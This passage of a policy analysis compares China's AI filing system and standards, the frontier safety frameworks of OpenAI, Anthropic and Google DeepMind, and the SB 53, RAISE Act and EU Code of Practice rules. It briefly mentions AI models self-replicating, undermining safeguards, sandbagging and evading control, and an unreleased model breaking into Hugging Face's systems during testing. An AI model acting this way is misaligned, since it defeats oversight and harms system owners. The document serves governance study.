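A smaller company that builds an app on Lantian's chatbot only needs to register with the local CAC office, because the model it calls has already been through the filing. The Guangzhou guide exempts the company from submitting a security assessment report.

### How many services have filed

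By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, and another 955 apps or functions built on filed models had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, the CAC accepted 133 new services, including three that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction.

Companies had filed 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025 (Xinhua, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025) and 748 by the end of that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. It is hard to tell how much of the increase reflects more applications and how much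 reflects faster or easier reviews.

The CAC recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, though developers update their models far more often. Most updates therefore seem to go ahead based on the provider's own reassessment, without a change to the public filing record. A filing number shows that reviewers accepted some version of the service, which may no longer be the version people are using.

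### Other routes to binding force

A mandatory standard is binding without the filing procedure. GB 45438-2025, on labeling AI-generated content, took effect on September 1, 2025, together with Labeling Measures from the CAC and other departments. The standard specifies how to mark content with visible or audible labels for users and with hidden labels in a file's metadata. Providers must follow it even if they completed their filing before it took effect.

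The authorities still use the filing to support the labeling rules. Article 12 of the Labeling Measures requires a provider to supply material about its labels when it completes an algorithm filing or a security assessment. The duty to label continues once a service is running. Zhitong Caijing (2025) carried a notice reminding generative AI services already online in Beijing to label their content.

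Labels suit a mandatory standard because an inspector can easily check whether a file has one. Deciding whether an answer harms the national image takes much more judgment. This may be one reason GB/T 45654 remains a recommended standard, and regulators may also like being able to revise it more easily.

GB/T 45654 would also become compulsory if a binding rule cited it, but Article 17 does not. Private contracts can have a similar effect. A bank that buys a chatbot for its employees could write GB/T 45654 into the purchase contract, and the supplier would then owe the bank a remedy if its model failed the tests. This would not require the CAC, so it could cover business services that never go through the filing.

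Local governments add a financial incentive. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), a compliance guide supported by a Beijing legal society and two other organizations, lists dozens of local subsidy policies connected to filing. Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area offers companies 1 million yuan for completing a generative AI filing. Hangzhou pays up to 500,000 yuan, based partly on what the company spent testing its model. Dongguan offers up to 1 million yuan to each company that develops products on top of filed models. These subsidies do not make the standard compulsory, but they give even a company with modest plans for a public launch a reason to meet it.

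The October 2025 amendment of the Cybersecurity Law added a new Article 20, which commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks. The article is in a chapter about what the state will support and promote, and AI Safety in China concluded that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. Its main practical value may be to give the CAC a more explicit legal basis for future measures on AI, unless the general AI law now under preparation provides a better one.

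### How far "de facto binding" is accurate

Experts have disagreed about how much power the filing gives the CAC. Bit Wise contrasts the views of the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang with those of Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of Chinese views on AI risk. Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a license. Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by refusing to accept it until a model satisfied them.

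The later evidence mostly favors Sheehan. In the Guangzhou procedure, two levels of government examine the model before it gets a number, and a simple registration would not need repeated technical reviews. The 2026 compliance guide describes filing as the key link between developing a technology and entering the market.

Zhang's view is closer to the legal form. The Interim Measures cover administrative permits in a separate article, and under China's Administrative Licensing Law a ministry cannot create a new license through its own measures. The same law requires an authority that refuses a license to give reasons and explain how to appeal. Because the CAC's procedure is formally a filing, a company that gets stuck in it may have a weaker claim to these protections.

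Reviewers also have considerable freedom to demand more or less than the standard does, so even a binding standard is not a fixed requirement. Lawyers told Bit Wise that a company may have to retrain its model several times until the CAC is satisfied. There was no official account of what the reviewers tested, though everyone interviewed expected content control to be central. In 2026 the compliance guide still described inconsistent standards and unclear procedures, so the problem outlasted the system's early months.

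Reviewers can probably also accept less than full compliance. The 2024 document allowed partial compliance and alternative measures, and the numbers in the 2025 appendix are formally only for reference. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The freedom to accept less is likely greatest for training data. Officials can judge a chatbot's answers themselves through a test account, but they cannot easily confirm that 98 percent of a huge training set is acceptable, so they have to rely heavily on the company's records. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets regulators demand an explanation of the data's sources and labeling. But checking that explanation takes far more work than trying out a chatbot, and according to one of Bit Wise's lawyers, the CAC was already struggling with the number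 of filings in 2024.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are by counting rejections, because the CAC publishes only the filings it accepts. One lawyer pointed out that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust its model and apply again. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had completed the procedure. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch them, so the figure is a poor measure of strictness.

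The standard can fairly be called "de facto binding" for a company about to launch a public chatbot, because the company would be foolish to ignore it. But it works more like a checklist that reviewers start from, so meeting every number does not guarantee acceptance, and a company that misses a few may still be accepted.

This flexibility could be useful if the CAC became more worried about catastrophic risks. The agency could start testing models for knowledge of biological weapons in its next reviews, without waiting for a new law or even a new standard. But companies would have no published pass mark to aim for, and the public might not learn that the tests existed.

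## How a company safety framework works

Company safety frameworks mostly cover the catastrophic dangers that GB/T 45654-2025 leaves out, and they contain few numbers. A developer chooses the kinds of catastrophe it will watch for, works out how a model could contribute to each, and describes the level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards. It tests each model against these descriptions, adds safeguards if the model has reached one of the levels, and decides whether to release it. The developer can also rewrite the framework.

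### If-then commitments

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains the reasoning behind if-then commitments. Karnofsky's follow-up (2024) includes the expensive part of the commitment, which is to delay deployment if needed.

At the time, Karnofsky thought that even the most powerful models could not yet pose catastrophic risks, but that this might change quickly and unpredictably. He wanted companies and governments to prepare without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

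Suppose one official expects that within a year a chatbot could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and another thinks this will never happen. They are unlikely to agree on whether to restrict chatbots today. But both could accept a rule that if tests show a model can do this, the public must not be able to get that help from it easily. The skeptic expects the rule to impose almost no burden, and the worried official gets protection if the danger emerges.

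The agreement is limited because the two officials must also agree on which test results would show that a model has reached the trigger. If the skeptic demands much stronger evidence, they will disagree again when the results come in. The safeguards also have to work by the time a model reaches the trigger, so the developer must start building them before then, when the skeptic still sees no reason to pay for them.

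### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies turned this idea into a shared promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen of the twenty signatories joined at the summit and the rest later. Most of the large American developers signed, and so did Zhipu AI, a Chinese one. The signatories promised to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training
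- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and check whether a model has reached them
- explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go ahead only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below it
- keep investing in their ability to do all this
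- assign responsibility and resources for it inside the company
- publish information about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit
- explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks, if they do

The fourth promise goes furthest because it commits signatories, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The companies also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

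The text left each company to set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company that sets a very high threshold can therefore keep the promise without changing much. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the published policies share, but the details differ considerably even among the three leading developers.

### Choosing risks and tracing how harm would happen

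OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets explicit criteria for which risks to track. The model must have a plausible route to causing severe harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be one that tools from about 2021 could not have caused at the same scale or cost, and it must be either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is roughly a hundred times the minimum that Zhang and colleagues use for a catastrophe, though OpenAI says its other safety measures cover smaller harms.

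Three categories meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. But a few months later Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, added a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

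Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, which is surprising given how much the other two companies focus on them.

After choosing a risk, the developer writes a threat model, which describes who would cause the harm and by what steps. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests whether a model helps with each. It also treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as separate threats, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop a model that acts on its own.

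OpenAI puts many loss-of-control risks in "research categories", which include self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests. These categories have no thresholds, but once a model reaches a threshold for another risk, such as cyberattacks, OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against misalignment.

### Thresholds and tests

Most thresholds describe a model's abilities in words. OpenAI has two in each category, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" for biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering work without a person. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are similar. The higher one applies if a well-resourced team could use a model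 in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies the thresholds.

The thresholds for automated AI research are more numerical. One way to reach Anthropic's is for AI to plausibly double the rate of AI progress. Suppose developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's productivity might not be enough, because twice as much research work does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

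OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is higher. One way to reach it is for a model to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure from different baselines.

Testing at OpenAI begins with automated evaluations, for which staff set a warning score in advance. If the results are worrying or unclear, the company can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals, and they give it the best available software tools. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal committee weighs all the evidence, so a score above the warning level is not decisive on its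 own.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. This put the burden of proof on those claiming a model was safe, and it affected Claude Opus 4 seven months later.

### Safeguards and the decision to release

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. To show that its safeguards against malicious users are sufficient, the company can argue that the model resists attempts to extract dangerous help, that monitors catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For safeguards against a misaligned model, it can argue, for example, that the model cannot act alone, or that people and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful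 actions.

A post about the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards do not say how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is a good one, because OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and its leadership decides what is sufficient.

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety framework in August 2026 but still applied the 2025 version's thresholds to its September release.

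| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment together with AI research |
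| Thresholds | Four, each with a company plan and a stricter recommendation for the whole industry | High and Critical for each risk | "Critical capability levels", plus another kind of level new in 3.1 |
| Who decides | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| If safeguards are not ready | Firm promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | No release at High; a halt to development at Critical | No general release until an internal body accepts the safety case (as in version 3.0) |

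At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The CEO appoints its members and can act without it, but a board committee can review the CEO's decisions and the board can reverse them.

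Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a new section on governance, which the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as thin. The analysis is positive about the higher security standard, which includes protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but concludes that the company still relies on its own judgment.

Anthropic has replaced its former promise to pause with a commitment to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In the more likely case of a close race in which some competitors are careless, Anthropic says only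 that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The companies also decide how to amend these documents. Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

### OpenAI's halt clause in practice

OpenAI's promise to halt development was first seriously tested in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. During a recent test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

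According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer but continued smaller-scale training. It also extended its automated monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

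By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI still judged its new safeguards sufficient. In tests that tried to bypass them, Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, and filters and monitors were meant to catch the rest. The company released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced.

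Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. The 2025 framework says to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI halted only some of it. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but Astra reached it first. Still, the delays were costly, and a company that regarded its framework as mere publicity would probably have avoided them. The Hugging Face break-in may have contributed to the delays as much as the threshold did.

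### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty over biological weapons in May 2025. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier models had operated under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

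Some of the evidence came from a trial described in the model's system card, Anthropic's published account of the tests. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only ordinary internet resources scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, and those who had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, averaged 42 percent.

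The trial was small, and a good written plan is still far from a working weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, though it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed it. Because its policy required a positive case for safety, the company launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

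The measures had two parts:

- Against misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass and block material on such weapons. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards), and gave exemptions to trusted users with legitimate work in the field.
- Against theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls. Certain actions needed two people's approval, for example, and limits on outgoing data would slow down anyone trying to copy the weights.

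The case is good evidence that an if-then commitment can work. Anthropic accepted costs and inconvenience for its customers because of a danger it had not proved. A rule that required proof of the danger would have let the model launch with weaker protection.

But on May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic stood to benefit from it, because it would otherwise have had to meet the stricter standard.

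The safeguards later turned out to have a gap. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that the classifiers did not cover 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The figure comes from Anthropic's own risk report, so the company at least disclosed the failure after finding it.

### The developer as its own judge

The main internal weakness of these frameworks is that the company that earns money from releasing the model also defines the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. This can cause problems even if nobody cheats, because many of the judgments are close, and a team under pressure to launch may settle most of them in favor of release.

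Developers can also be wrong about their models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Whether a threshold has been met can depend heavily on how it is interpreted, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. In July 2026, the company clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed progress enough to keep its overall rate constant. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's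 early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models". The day before, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. But some of Anthropic's promises, including those on delay, depend on whether it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold, so an outsider cannot easily tell which promises now apply.

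Developers reply that only they have the knowledge and access to do this work. Only the developer can easily produce a version of an unreleased model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and its staff know best how to bring out the model's full capabilities. The tests also go out of date quickly, which Anthropic gave as a reason for no longer having its board approve them in advance. If a regulator wrote a fixed test into a standard, that test might soon measure the wrong thing.

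This reply is more convincing about knowledge of models than about knowledge of weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and plans to consult the U.S. government on that risk. Anthropic writes that third parties, rather than the developers themselves, should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough.

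Developers also have some choice over how much access outsiders get. METR could review Anthropic's research risks because the company gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Qualified outsiders can evidently do some of this work when a developer gives them access.

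## How Western law attaches to company safety frameworks

Since January 1, 2026, a large developer that departs from its own safety framework breaks California law. The statute lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. The state can penalize the developer for not following its framework or for misleading people about it. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU also relies on company frameworks, but its AI Act contains safety duties that apply regardless of a framework's content.

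The American version goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The main aim is to gather evidence for later policy, and Singer and colleagues expect later laws to go further.

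### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

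- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition does not seem to cover some deadly attacks because of its wording on human oversight. If a criminal group closely directs a model throughout an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however many people die. OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose to include cyberattacks in their frameworks, but SB 53 does not clearly require developers to plan for cyberattacks that humans supervise.

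A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and checking whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
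5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that the company carries all this out
10. managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

These topics closely follow what the leading companies were already publishing, and the legislature left the substance to the companies. For example, a developer has to explain its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes.

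When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It sends its assessments of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public doesn't see them. Most governments receive less information than this about unreleased models.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most dangerous model, the developer would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft until someone was hurt.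 No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

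SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53. That law is less useful if the engineer sees a danger that breaks no rule, which can easily happen when the company writes the rules.

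The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a developer that barely exceeds the revenue threshold, this is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were tougher. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal use confidential. An earlier California Assembly analysis describes annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols, but the final law does not include them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the final law also leaves updates to the key definitions to the legislature, whereas earlier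 drafts would have let the attorney general make them.

### What the device catches and what it misses

SB 53 works best against a developer that quietly ignores its own promises. If a company's framework commits it to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date, it has violated the statute. If it then tells the public that it followed the framework, it has probably committed a second violation. The law also covers companies that would otherwise publish nothing, or much less than their competitors.

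Law that holds companies to their own frameworks is much weaker against a poor framework that a company follows faithfully. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model with dangerous biological abilities until outside experts have spent 1,000 hours trying to break its safeguards. Another promises to "consider appropriate measures". The first stops the experts after 900 hours and releases its model. The second considers some measures, adopts none and releases a similar model. Only the first developer has broken its framework and could face a penalty, even though its model is almost certainly safer.

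Companies have a reason to write vaguely if they can be fined for violating their own frameworks, because every number and every "must" creates a possible violation. Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in some situations would be very hard to enforce, while a firm promise to pause would be easier. Criticism from customers, employees and journalists may push companies to be more specific, but these groups can't impose fines.

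The ban on misleading statements limits the problem somewhat, because it does not depend on the framework. A developer that calls a model safe while its own tests show serious danger may violate SB 53 even if its framework promised almost nothing. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception may well protect a company that honestly underestimates its model, as OpenAI said it did before the Hugging Face break-in.

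A developer can also change its promises. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, a kind of revision the statute allows. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a company could loosen a requirement, release a model the following week and publish its reasons afterwards.

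Even a firm promise can be hard to interpret. For example, a court asked to enforce OpenAI's halt clause would have to decide whether the partial pause of August 2026 satisfied the clause, with little guidance from the statute.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced the original text with text modeled on California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026.

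The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same ten topics and the same ban on misleading statements. It therefore has the same gaps for supervised cyberattacks and stolen weights. It differs mostly in how much the state can ask for.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics |
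| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Timing of reports on internal use | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the state agrees to |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
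| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |

New York's most important addition is probably a new office within the Department of Financial Services that will be able to make rules. It can require developers to report and publish more, including about what happened after an incident. The words "in detail" in the act also give the state a better argument against a framework that consists mostly of good intentions. But the office's rules must be for carrying out the act and improving transparency, so it probably could not order a developer to adopt a lower threshold for biological weapons.

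A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contact persons. The requirement somewhat resembles China's filing, but New York doesn't test the model or decide whether it is safe enough to launch. The late fee is $1,000 a day, and developers also share the cost of running the state office.

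New York's act gives whistleblowers weaker protection than California's. But the state's general labor law already protects employees who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so the practical difference is smaller than it appears in the table.

Illinois has gone further on audits. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modeled on the other two (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that large developers will need yearly independent audits as well as frameworks. Audits make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework unnoticed, but an auditor who checks only for compliance will still pass a weak framework. California has since begun to prepare for AI auditing more generally. Xinhua's *California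 enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029.

### The EU's Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

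The obligations in Article 55 of the EU AI Act are broad, but they bind a provider directly. A company that followed a weak framework perfectly could still violate Article 55 by failing to mitigate a risk adequately. In California, the same company would have a good defense.

The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025, adds detail to Article 55, and signatories can rely on it to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter calls for a framework much like those developers already had, but it specifies more of the content, including four risks that every signatory must consider. The cyber category applies whether or not a person supervises the model, so it covers the criminal group that SB 53 seems to miss.

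The signatory must explain how it will decide whether the risk at each of its capability tiers is acceptable. Because at least one tier lies beyond its current models, it must consider safeguards in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, or else hold back or withdraw the model. The signatory still decides where each tier begins and how much risk is too much, but it must send its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must normally also send a report on each new model by the time the model reaches the EU market.

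The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Developers must report a theft of weights even if nobody has been hurt. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than in New York, where the developer has 72 hours if the death results from a critical safety incident.

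By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. A company that does not sign may have to answer more questions from the AI Office about how it complies with Article 55.

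Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The EU's approach falls between those of the American states and China because a company proposes its own measures, but a public authority can reject them on substance. Unlike China, the EU has no published pass marks like those in GB/T 45654 and does not require a provider to have a filing number before launch. It may move closer to the Chinese approach if European standards bodies write a harmonized standard for these models. Under the AI Act, a provider that met such a standard would be legally presumed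 to comply, a benefit the Code does not offer.

### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Congress could override the American state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. SB 53 was still in force, and New York's law was still due to take effect in January 2027.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists other ways the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's, where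 they conflict with it.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one before any court ruled on the suits by the Justice Department and xAI against the original. Federal pressure may therefore affect state laws even if no court ever rules on the legal argument.

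The main bill in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft contained a three-year pre-emption clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It proposes audits and transparency reports, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded it as pending in committee.

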